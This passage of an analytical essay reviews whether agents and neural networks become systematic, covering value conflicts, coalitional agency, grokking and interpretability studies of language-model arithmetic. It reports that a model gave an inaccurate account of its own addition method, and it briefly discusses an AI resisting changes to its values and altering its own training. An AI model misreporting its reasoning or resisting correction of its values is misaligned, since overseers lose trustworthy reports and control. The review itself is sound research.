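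List and Pettit proved more generally that a group can't always reach complete and consistent judgements if it has to accept any consistent views its members might hold, count all members equally, and decide every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. Confusingly, they call the last condition "systematicity". A court that derives its conclusions from its premises violates this condition, because it decides the two differently. So the theorem shows that the court has to give something up, but not that it has to adopt a hierarchy of ideas. Courts have other reasons to prefer one, such as having to explain their decisions to the people who lose.

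### Weighing values that stay separate

In the discussion of *Value systematization*, a commenter objected that people with conflicting moral rules don't shut down when the rules clash. They hesitate and then choose. We could say that such a person has two utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies each rule, and that she chooses the outcome with the highest total:

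u₁ + u₂

Her values stay separate, and neither is a special case of the other. Ngo replied that this model is wrong for people who live by rules, because the point of living that way is to reject maximising. The commenter answered that we can still describe a rule as a set of probabilities for how the person will act, and then turn those probabilities into utilities. Ngo said this only moves the problem, because the choice now depends on the exact strength of each rule, and since clashes are rare, small differences in strength can decide them.

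A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that when nothing else is at stake, a person keeps a rule of strength u with probability

1 / (1 + e^−u)

If "don't lie" has a strength of 5 and "don't hurt people" has a strength of 7, she will break the first rule about 7 times in 1,000 and the second about once in 1,000. We could watch her for a long time without noticing the difference. But when she can keep only one of the rules, the odds are e^(7−5), or about 7.4 to 1, that she will choose not to hurt people. If we swap the two strengths, her everyday behaviour looks almost the same, but the odds in a clash become about 7.4 to 1 in favour of not lying.

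Ngo is right that her past behaviour may not settle what she should do, but she doesn't need a deeper principle to decide. She could choose an exchange rate between honesty and kindness, perhaps arbitrarily, and stick to it. She would then be coherent even though her two values have nothing in common.

An agent with separate values can simplify them too. The commenter gave the example of a value that the agent's other values always outweigh. The agent can delete that value to save calculation, since it never affects what the agent does. The list of values gets shorter but does not become a hierarchy.

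### Letting the strongest impulse win

Another commenter asked why an agent shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. That would settle conflicts, and it may suit an agent with a body, since an animal dying of thirst should look for water whatever its other plans.

But feelings change with the circumstances. Someone might pay to join a gym in the morning, when she feels ambitious, and pay to cancel in the evening, when she feels tired. She might also choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. An agent like this can lose money in much the same way as the one that kept swapping A, B and C.

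However, the solution is to make the impulses more stable, and stable impulses don't need to be systematic. If her desire for exercise always outweighed her desire for rest by the same amount, she would stop wasting money on the gym, even without a theory of the good life from which both desires followed.

Keeping drives separate also has an advantage. Hunger and thirst are only rough guides to what the body needs, and each can go wrong. If an animal replaced them with a single measure of bodily well-being, a fault in that measure would affect everything it did.

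### Exceptions and principles

An agent can also settle each conflict as it comes up. One commenter suggested that someone with two conflicting rules might simply add a special case in which one rule overrides the other. We can picture each rule as covering a region in the space of possible situations. Every new decision moves the border between the regions a little, so the rules change as the agent gains experience.

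The commenter compared this to learning chess, and quoted a passage by the chess player Josh Waitzkin. A beginner learns how the pieces move and how much each is worth. She then learns principles for coordinating them, and at first has to work out which ones apply. As she improves, she discovers that the pieces' values are not fixed. Rooks work better with bishops than with knights, for instance, while a queen and knight tend to be better than a queen and bishop. Waitzkin describes a new layer of principles made up of exceptions to the earlier ones. In time the player absorbs those too, and more exceptions follow. On this account, stronger players are often less attached to general principles.

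This seems to be the opposite of what Ngo would predict, but his point about ballooning concepts applies here. Suppose the right verdict on each of the first-aider's 190 pairs of rules also depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the patient is conscious and whether an ambulance is on its way. The ten circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, so a complete list of verdicts would have 194,560 entries. If each circumstance made each rule somewhat more or less important, she would need only 20 weights and 200 adjustments to them.

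The long list would take up little room in a computer, about 24 kilobytes at one bit per entry. Learning it is much harder. If the first-aider met ten new kinds of clash every day, she would need more than 50 years to see them all, and until then she would keep running into cases her list didn't cover. *Value systematization* makes a related concession that neural networks probably need to prioritise simplicity less than human brains do, because brains are much more limited in size and in the data they learn from.

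Even then, she could handle a new case by treating it like the most similar old one. Judges in common-law countries do this when they look for a precedent. They can decide new cases sensibly for a long time before anyone states a principle that covers them all, if anyone ever does.

The ballooning argument is strongest when the decisions are arbitrary. If the first-aider had tossed a coin for each of the 194,560 entries, no principle could shorten the list, but if the entries follow a pattern, she can benefit from finding it. Another commenter pointed out that chess players have such a pattern to find, because every rule and every exception serves the single aim of winning. The first commenter replied that the mind learns from feedback in the same way whether or not the feedback is objective. I think this is true of the learning process, but the first-aider's exceptions to "don't lie" may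 not follow from anything, whereas a chess player's exceptions all follow from the rules of chess and the aim of winning, even if nobody can do the derivation.

### Agents made of smaller agents

Ngo has since developed a theory in which an agent settles conflicts between its goals without merging those goals. *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats the goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain with one another.

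Ngo's main example of why subagents shouldn't merge involves cake. In economics, a rational agent is usually one that maximises expected utility, meaning that it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. John Harsanyi proved that if several such agents combine into one agent of the same kind, then under some reasonable-looking conditions the new agent must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob have ten cakes and that each values every cake equally. If their weights are a and b, and Alice gets x cakes, the merged agent's utility is

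U = ax + b(10 − x) = 10b + (a − b)x

If a is larger than b, Alice should get all the cakes, and if b is larger, Bob should. If the weights are equal, every split is equally good, so the slightest incentive could lead the merged agent to give everything to one of them. So the merged agent never strictly prefers an even split, whatever the weights. As Ngo points out, it can't strictly prefer tossing a coin either, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to its best possible prize. And if Alice and Bob did toss a coin, the loser would be tempted to back out.

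The example depends on Alice and Bob caring as much about the tenth cake as about the first. If each one's utility were the square root of the number of cakes, a merged agent with equal weights would want to split them evenly, since √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 is more than √10 ≈ 3.16. A commenter argued that if they do value every cake equally, they should be happy to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, because each would get more on average. Ngo agreed, but replied that this arrangement fails once the bargaining is slightly less idealised. Each would have a reason to lie about the costs, and whoever learned that they would get nothing would have a reason to break the deal.

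He would rather have subagents agree on a procedure that nobody has much reason to cheat. In the classic example, "I cut, you choose", Alice cuts a cake into two pieces she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Each gets at least half by their own standards, and they don't have to trust each other or agree on what makes a piece good.

In 2025 Ngo sketched how an agent might use different procedures for different kinds of conflict. Subagents could settle conflicting predictions in a market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on what to value. The market is an especially clear example of how an agent can become coherent even if none of its subagents understands much. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow sells for 60p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't rain sells for 50p. A trader can sell one of each for £1.10, pay out exactly £1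 whatever happens, and keep 10p. Traders can do this without knowing anything about the weather, and they will go on doing it until the two prices add up to £1, as probabilities should.

This theory doesn't fit well with Ngo's earlier analogy, in which a mind with systematic representations is like a company with few competing power blocs, because a coalition has several power blocs and good rules for dealing with them. In a later discussion, Ngo defended keeping subagents whose concepts don't overlap. If one subagent proposes a clever and complicated plan, he wants another to be able to object that the plan will fail by its own rules of thumb, even if it can't criticise the plan in the plan's own terms. He also compared merging different sets of concepts to merging political factions, where the new party usually neglects some of what the old ones cared about. He expects this way of thinking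 to describe even AI systems that are significantly more capable than people.

However, coalitions may not last. A country has courts to enforce contracts, but *Coalitional agency* acknowledges that nothing obvious enforces agreements inside a mind. An agent that has learned a lot since it made a promise may see that keeping it would be a serious mistake. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so agents might learn to be loyal to themselves over time. He presents this as an idea to investigate rather than a result.

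A critic has argued that subagents might avoid bargaining by picking one at random to be in charge. Ngo replied that this would be very wasteful. He is right if each subagent's utility is the square root of the number of cakes it gets, because a half chance of ten cakes is then worth about 1.58 to each and five cakes for certain are worth 2.24. But a merged agent would also have split the cakes evenly in that case. If each extra cake is worth the same to Alice and Bob, a half chance of ten cakes is worth exactly as much as five for certain. In both cases, either a random leader or a merged agent does as well as the coalition, so Ngo's case has to depend on problems of trust and on subagents with different concepts.

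Bargaining also takes effort. Twenty subagents would need 190 negotiations if every pair bargained. *Coalitional agency* mentions Robin Hanson's idea that organisations rot when the boundaries between their parts break down, and accepts that a coalition risks this by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. Ngo suggests giving each subagent its own area of responsibility, or reorganising them from time to time. Reorganisation might make the agent more systematic, but clear boundaries could make it less so, since each subagent could keep using its own concepts.

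### From coherence to systematicity

Conflict gives an agent good reasons to become coherent. To conclude that the agent will become systematic, Ngo must also assume that most of the things in conflict follow from something simpler and that the agent has enough reason to find it.

The first-aider's rules probably meet this condition. People invented them to keep patients alive and prevent further injury. If she understands this and knows how injuries work, she can see that leaving someone in a burning car is usually far more dangerous than moving him. She can also settle a clash that nobody has taught her about. Her 20 weights are no longer separate facts, because she can work out from each rule's purpose roughly how much it matters in a given case.

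Her wish to stay with the driver and her wish to get home may be different. A utilitarian would say that both matter only because they affect people's welfare, but she might reply that her love for her children isn't a special case of anything. If so, a unifying principle would change what she wants rather than organise what she already wants, and an agent that wants to keep its values has a reason to resist that.

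The agent also needs a reason to look for principles. If it keeps meeting the same 190 conflicts, a list of how to settle each one is enough. A principle becomes much more useful when the agent keeps meeting new kinds of conflict and does badly if it settles them wrongly.

Ngo thinks it reasonable to assume that highly capable minds will have ways to notice and correct parts of their thinking that "don't make sense". A commenter asked what that phrase meant. If it means that thoughts contradict each other, correcting them makes the agent coherent, but the agent could do this with weights or a vote instead of a unifying principle. If it means that no principle unites the thoughts, Ngo is already assuming that capable minds will systematize. *Coalitional agency* similarly assumes that agents have a goal of systematizing their other goals, so how systematic such an agent becomes depends on how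 much bargaining power that goal has.

The premise is most plausible for predictions. An agent's predictions are all about the same world, where a few regularities often explain many events, and new cases keep showing which predictions were wrong. Rules are more like predictions when they all serve one purpose, as in chess or first aid. Goals that an agent acquired separately and cares about for their own sake may have no simpler source.

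## Does training push neural networks towards systematic representations?

Systematic representations might help a mind spread information and resolve its conflicts, but a mind will have them only if some process produces them. For a neural network, that process is training, at least initially. An agent that can think about its own thinking might later reorganise the representations it formed in training.

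### Learning to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3. The clock can have any number of hours. With 113 hours, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 addition problems, and researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

When small networks learn tasks like this, they often get their training problems right long before they can solve any others. If training continues, they learn to solve the others too. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed success in 2022 and called it grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example with division on a 97-hour clock. A small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, solved 99% of its training problems after fewer than 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on problems it hadn't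 seen stayed near zero for tens of thousands of updates and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network does after it has grokked modular addition. It treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

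cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scores each possible answer based on how closely its angle matches the total. On a 113-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so with one circle the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998. To separate them more clearly, the network uses several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and adds up the scores. This works because only the right answer scores well on every circle.

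This is a small example of what Ngo has in mind. Before grokking, the network stores a separate answer for each training sum. Afterwards, it uses a few circles and one formula to compute all 12,769 answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular structure develops gradually, well before test accuracy rises, so the change is less sudden than the rise in test scores.

### When a general solution costs less

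A network that has memorised its training problems already has a loss close to zero, so it isn't obvious why further training should change anything. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay, the training program minimises

L = (loss on the predictions) + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

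where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network gets every training problem right, it can still reduce the first term by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which increase the second term. Suppose the network contains two mechanisms, or circuits, that both give the right answers. Training will strengthen the one that achieves more confidence with smaller weights and weaken the other. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient.

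Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new answer. A general solution already covers the new examples, so it doesn't need larger weights. As an invented example, suppose that each stored answer adds 1 to the sum of the squared weights, and that this sum is always 1,400 for the general solution. With 500 training examples, memorising gives a much smaller sum than the general solution, but with 5,000 it gives a sum more than three times as large. The two sums are equal at 1,400 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

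Grokking also requires the network to learn the general solution more slowly than the memorized one. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, Varma and colleagues saw no delay in generalization, and in one where the general circuit was less efficient, it never took over. They don't know why general circuits take longer to develop in real networks.

To measure how large the weights must be for memorising alone, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which followed no rule. As predicted, networks with more examples to memorise needed larger weights to reach the same confidence. Networks that used the trigonometric method needed weights of about the same size regardless of the number of examples.

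Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict an effect that nobody had reported. They took networks that could already do every sum and went on training them on only a few. If the number of sums was below the critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. This "ungrokking" happened at the same dataset size whether the weight penalty was strong or weak, as the theory implies. The networks lost a perfect general solution because their further training included too few sums to favour it over memorising, which suggests that a mind that becomes systematic may not stay that way.

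### How far the result extends

Later experiments partly support the link between grokking and smaller weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed the weights in 20 networks. In all 14 that showed a clear delay between memorising and generalising, the weights shrank overall between those two points, and networks whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same set-up grok when their weights reach nearly the same overall size, even if changing the size of the training steps makes this take seven times as long. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found similar overall sizes at grokking in five networks that differed in other respects.

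But networks can also grok without weight decay. In experiments in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), some networks reached general solutions while their weights were growing. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews results of this kind and concludes that weights don't have to shrink for grokking to happen. Varma and colleagues, who knew that grokking could happen without weight decay, suspect that training itself similarly tends to favour general solutions and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

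The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests eight strengths on arithmetic on a 97-hour clock, with ten networks at each strength.

| Strength of the penalty | Networks that grokked | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.01 | None | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
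| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | None | – |

A network that has grokked may later lose its general solution. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes networks whose ability to generalise collapsed late in training.

Another limitation is that modular addition has a perfect rule. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation assumes only two groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. They expect real tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly a network learns them. The best available solution to a real task might then be a rule that usually works, plus a list of exceptions.

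### Learning many tasks at once

Training on a wider range of tasks might push networks towards general concepts even without a weight penalty. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about underlying variables that were thoroughly mixed in the inputs. The networks learned to represent the variables separately.

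For example, suppose a network receives a scrambled signal that depends on an object's size and brightness. If it has to answer only one question, such as whether the object is large and bright enough to need moving, it can sort the signals into two groups and discard everything else. If it has to answer twenty questions that each weigh size and brightness differently, two groups are not enough, but it can answer them all easily if it works out the size and brightness first. To check whether it has done so, researchers can train a probe to tell large objects from small ones using only dark objects, then test it on bright ones. The probe will still work if the network represents size the same way for both. Johnston and Fusi call such representations abstract, and found that they help a network learn new tasks from a few examples.

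Keeping variables separate also saves space, just as naming an object's colour and shape separately does. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers save space this way, representing each independent part of the world in its own region of their activation space. Training also seems to keep variables apart in an experiment from *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026). A fully trained network kept two variables separate as evidence came in, while a network with only its input and output connections trained, and random ones in between, gradually mixed them up.

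However, networks don't always separate what they could. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied a task with eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. For each object, the network had to output a series of left and right turns, which depended only on these three features, and a behaviour unique to that object. Its input gave the object's features and its position, which was different for every object. The network could therefore learn the turns from the features, or separately for each position.

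A network that relies on the features can learn the turns from far fewer objects than one that relies on positions. Jarvis and colleagues studied linear networks, which only multiply and add. If such a network relies on the features, it can learn from three objects unless two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Three random objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. If the network relies on positions, it must be trained on all eight. Yet Jarvis and colleagues proved that, for every task of this type, an ordinary network never learns to rely on the features alone. Networks made of separate modules could do so, but only when the modules were divided exactly as the task was. Jarvis and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic networks that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

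The two studies probably got different results because their networks had to output different things. All of Johnston and Fusi's tasks depended on the same few variables. In the other study, the special behaviours made it useful for the network to identify each object individually, and it then used that information for the turns as well. Most real subjects, such as animals, involve both general patterns and many names, dates and peculiarities that can't be derived from anything else, so we shouldn't expect training to separate the patterns from the individual facts cleanly.

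### One skull, two networks

A network can also perform perfectly while having disorganised internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point in the picture and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The website then produced new pictures by making random changes to the networks behind the chosen ones. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull.

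The results look identical, but because the input is just a position, researchers can draw what every unit in each network does. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull depend mostly on the same units, and different units control the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

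Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations fractured, because the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one thing, such as the two sides of the face, and entangled, because changing one feature also disturbs others. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. This is close to what Ngo would expect of a more systematic mind, so the hypothesis directly challenges the idea that good performance comes with systematicity.

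The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of units and at random changes to all the weights. These checks address a possible objection: a network can spread a feature across many units, so researchers who look at single units could miss order that is there. The difference also remained in networks trained with simpler, standard units.

More seriously, nothing in training required the network to learn the symmetry. It saw every point in the picture, so it never had to predict one side of the skull from the other. Similarly, a grokking experiment wouldn't test generalisation if the network trained on every possible problem. Kumar and colleagues accept that the result might change if a network had to draw two skulls, or a trillion, but they didn't run this experiment. The network might then learn that skulls are symmetrical, or it might just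 become a larger mess that makes fewer mistakes.

The Picbreeder network also had an unusual history. People guided its evolution by choosing pictures, and people like symmetrical ones. Its ancestors produced symmetrical pictures long before any looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters more generally. A child learns to add before learning calculus, but a language model is trained on both from the start and may develop a separate way of adding for use in calculus.

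Kumar and colleagues also point to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They note that GPT-4 may have had one procedure for adding anything, or separate procedures for more kinds of object than GPT-3 had.

### Benefits that come too late

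If unified representations are better, we might expect training to favour them. But some of the benefits appear only when the network has to learn something else. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. They built a network by hand that computes something like

y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

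with k = 1. If we train this network to make the right arm of the V slightly steeper, a small increase in k is enough, and the left arm becomes steeper too. If we then train the right arm back to its original slope, the left arm also returns. An ordinary trained network has no weight that does the job of k, so each round of training on the right arm tends to damage the left.

Lehman and Stanley repeated such rounds many times and also tested networks from Picbreeder. In both experiments, the unified networks forgot substantially less than ordinary ones, but only if the new training suited their existing structure. When the new slope was too far from the old one, training could destroy the symmetry. Both experiments are tiny, but they show how a network can lack a useful kind of order because its original task never rewarded it.

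Researchers can reward a network directly for having regular activation patterns. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activation patterns of the first, and penalised the first when its patterns were hard to reconstruct. In their modular-division experiments, the best version of this method made a typical network grok in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. With no weight decay in either case, the method cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These figures exclude the computation used to train the second network. The results suggest that regular patterns help networks to generalise and that ordinary training encourages them only weakly. But Sheppard and colleagues designed the penalty to produce regular patterns, so their networks aren't examples of systematicity arising by default.

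### How language models do sums

Arithmetic is a good test for language models because it has simple, exact rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, with between 6 and 70 billion weights, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general method or a table of memorised answers.

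For example, one unit responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those 31 numbers. Another rule might respond when both numbers are even and raise the scores of even answers, which leaves 16 candidates. A third might respond to a 6 minus an 8 in the final column and raise the scores of answers that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. With one more rule for answers between 155 and 165, the model would arrive at 158, although none of these rules is a general method for subtracting.

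In one of the models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to a rule of this sort. To check that the rules mattered, they disabled the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because the other rules still favored the right answer. When they disabled the units for several of the rules that applied to a problem, the model usually failed.

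They also looked at versions of another model, Pythia, saved during its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and even the earliest version that was good at arithmetic relied on them. Nothing like grokking happened, at least before training stopped.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Numbers get larger along the length of the helix, and the turns capture patterns that repeat, such as the last digit. The models combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers use to produce the answer. Small networks learn a similar method when they grok modular addition.

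The two accounts may be partly compatible. A unit that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be detecting the position along the helix, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 could be detecting the position around it. But Nikankin and colleagues discussed earlier evidence of such repeating patterns and argued that they explain only part of what the models do. Their study also covers subtraction, multiplication and division, while the helix study is about addition. However, they based their categories on patterns that people can recognise, so they might have mistaken pieces of a general method for separate rules.

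Language models may be more systematic in choosing an arithmetic operation than in carrying it out. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models first turn a word problem into an abstract representation of the operation, which is the same across different wordings, and only then calculate. Such a model would represent addition problems about pencils and about chickens as the same operation, but would still add using a collection of narrow rules.

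These results may not generalize to other models. The models tested process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they can't easily use the column-by-column method that children learn. A model that processes each digit separately might learn something more general. The models are also well behind the best current ones. Still, they were trained on an enormous amount of text, some of which explains exactly how to add, and that was apparently not enough to make them rely on the rule.

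### Room to be untidy

This evidence fits Ngo's own remark that artificial networks need simplicity less than brains do, because they have more room and more data. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers so that the total is at most 1,000. Recording each answer takes about 10 bits, or 5 million bits for the full table. Even if Llama 3 could store only one bit in each of its 8 billion weights, the table would take up less than 0.1% of them. The model needs room for many other things, but lack of space is not a strong reason for it to learn the general rule for addition.

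More data has two opposite effects. A model that has seen most common sums many times has less need of a rule for them, as Ngo suggests. But if Varma and colleagues are right, more distinct examples make memorising less efficient relative to a general solution. The variety of the data therefore matters more than the amount. Training on a million copies of the same hundred sums, for example, would do little to push a network towards learning addition.

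Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, should discourage a network from duplicating long calculations, even when the network has plenty of room. Suppose a unit passes on a signal through one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. The sum of their squares is 2. Ten copies of the unit could do the same job with weights of about 0.32, since each would pass on a tenth of the signal, and the sum would still be 2. But if the signal has to pass through three weights in a row, the sum is 3 for one copy and about 6.5 for ten. Even with this penalty, training may not merge two calculations that have already developed separately, because the network might perform worse during the change.

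### Can a mind tidy itself up?

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first artificial minds to be a mess by default, full of improvised parts with tangled connections. But he also expects that an AI that becomes vastly more intelligent than people will have resolved many of its internal tensions, and guesses that its design will end up clean. He was mainly discussing how an AI pursues goals, and gave no argument for these expectations. If they also apply to representations, Ngo's claim could be true only of minds that have reworked themselves after training.

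People revise their own ideas. Kumar and colleagues compare this to suddenly realising that two maps show the same place, which can happen without new information. Ngo gives the example of Darwin. People had long noticed that animals seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed up with religious beliefs. The theory of evolution explained the fit and also changed the idea of fitness itself. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues thought that language models had no clear equivalent to this deliberate reorganisation.

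An AI system could revise itself in several ways. It could work out a principle by reasoning in words and keep a note of it. This might make its answers more systematic, but its weights would not change, and it would have to consult the note each time. It could also train on its own conclusions. That would change its weights, but by the same training rule that produced the heuristics, so it might store the principle as one more fact and keep using those heuristics to do addition. Or it could change how it trains, for example by adding a penalty like the one Sheppard and colleagues designed. The AI would then be engineering its own systematicity, although no person had planned it.

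The agent would also have to detect that it had something to reorganise. A model that adds one way for physics and another for shopping may be unable to detect the difference directly. It could do so indirectly, by writing out a long addition step by step and comparing the result with its immediate answer. But where the two agree, it has little reason to do anything further.

An agent that wants to keep its values has a reason to resist systematising them, but it can adopt a better theory of badgers without giving up anything it cares about. Reorganising knowledge still takes effort, though, and that effort is wasted on subjects where the old methods work and new problems are unlikely. A mind that revises itself may therefore become systematic in some areas and stay messy in others. If Lehman and Stanley's results carry over to larger systems, an agent that never stops learning has the most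 to gain from systematic representations, because learning something new would then disrupt less of what it already knows.

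## Are the internal representations of more capable models more systematic?

Ngo claims that a more intelligent mind should have more systematic representations than a less intelligent one. The best evidence would come from looking inside models of different ability and measuring how much of its knowledge each one can derive from a few simple principles. The studies discussed here measure only related properties, such as whether a model uses the same concept in several languages, or whether different models group things in the same way. Some compare weaker models with stronger ones, but often only two or three, which may differ in training as well as size.

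### One concept in three languages

A model that can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese might store a separate answer for each language, or it might use one concept of smallness and translate the result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tests this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for them made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something people have a name for, such as a phrase, a mood or a plan.

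In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts.

They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". They could also change only the language. This is good evidence of compositional systematicity, because the operation, the word and the language behave like exchangeable parts. But the synonym features took effect only at about four times their usual strength, so the swap may not show exactly how the model normally works.

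To compare models, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features each version activated. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 300 features in English and 300 in Chinese, and 200 are the same, the overlap is 200/400 = 0.5. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model. The difference was especially noticeable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

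Anthropic summarises this as shared circuitry increasing with model scale. Ngo would predict this, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also had to interpret each model through a set of features, so some of the difference could come from how well the features fit each model. Anthropic had earlier made a looser comparison, in which features from Claude 3.0 Sonnet were deeper and more abstract than the "rather superficial" ones from a toy language model.

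Sharing representations across languages doesn't seem to depend on having one dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varies the proportion of English in the training data and reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates. English is still privileged in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features for largeness connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

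A shared concept makes information easier to transfer, since a model can use in Chinese what it learned in English. It also removes duplicates, which brings the model closer to what Kumar and colleagues call a unified representation. But representing largeness only once doesn't mean the model derives anything about it from a simpler principle.

### A narrow rule with many uses

The same research shows that a model can use the same rule in many contexts even if the rule isn't general. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately looks up that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. It then combines these results to get 95. This closely resembles the collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

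But the feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict the end time of an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, which is minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

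A count of shared features would therefore make this model's addition look systematic, although the shared feature is an entry in a lookup table. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the general rule taught in school, carrying the one, which it hadn't used. Examples like these are also selective, because the researchers' method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

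### More features than dimensions

A model's activation pattern is a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. If each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the model could read any feature without interference from the rest, but it could store only m features. Language models have to represent more than fifty thousand words and word fragments in a few thousand dimensions at most, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

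Features stored in superposition interfere with one another. With three features in a plane, the best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activation still has a component of cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the other two directions, although neither of those features is present. The usual measure of interference is the square of this overlap, here 0.25. Superposition works well when most features are inactive most of the time, because few features are then active at once to interfere with one another.

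Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how interference depends on width. They trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features x into m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wᵀx,  y = max(0, Wh + b)

Each row of W is the direction for one feature. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, the networks stored the most common features cleanly and dropped the rest. When Liu and colleagues instead encouraged every row to have length 1, the networks stored nearly all the features in superposition. The error was then inversely proportional to m for a wide range of assumptions about how common each feature was.

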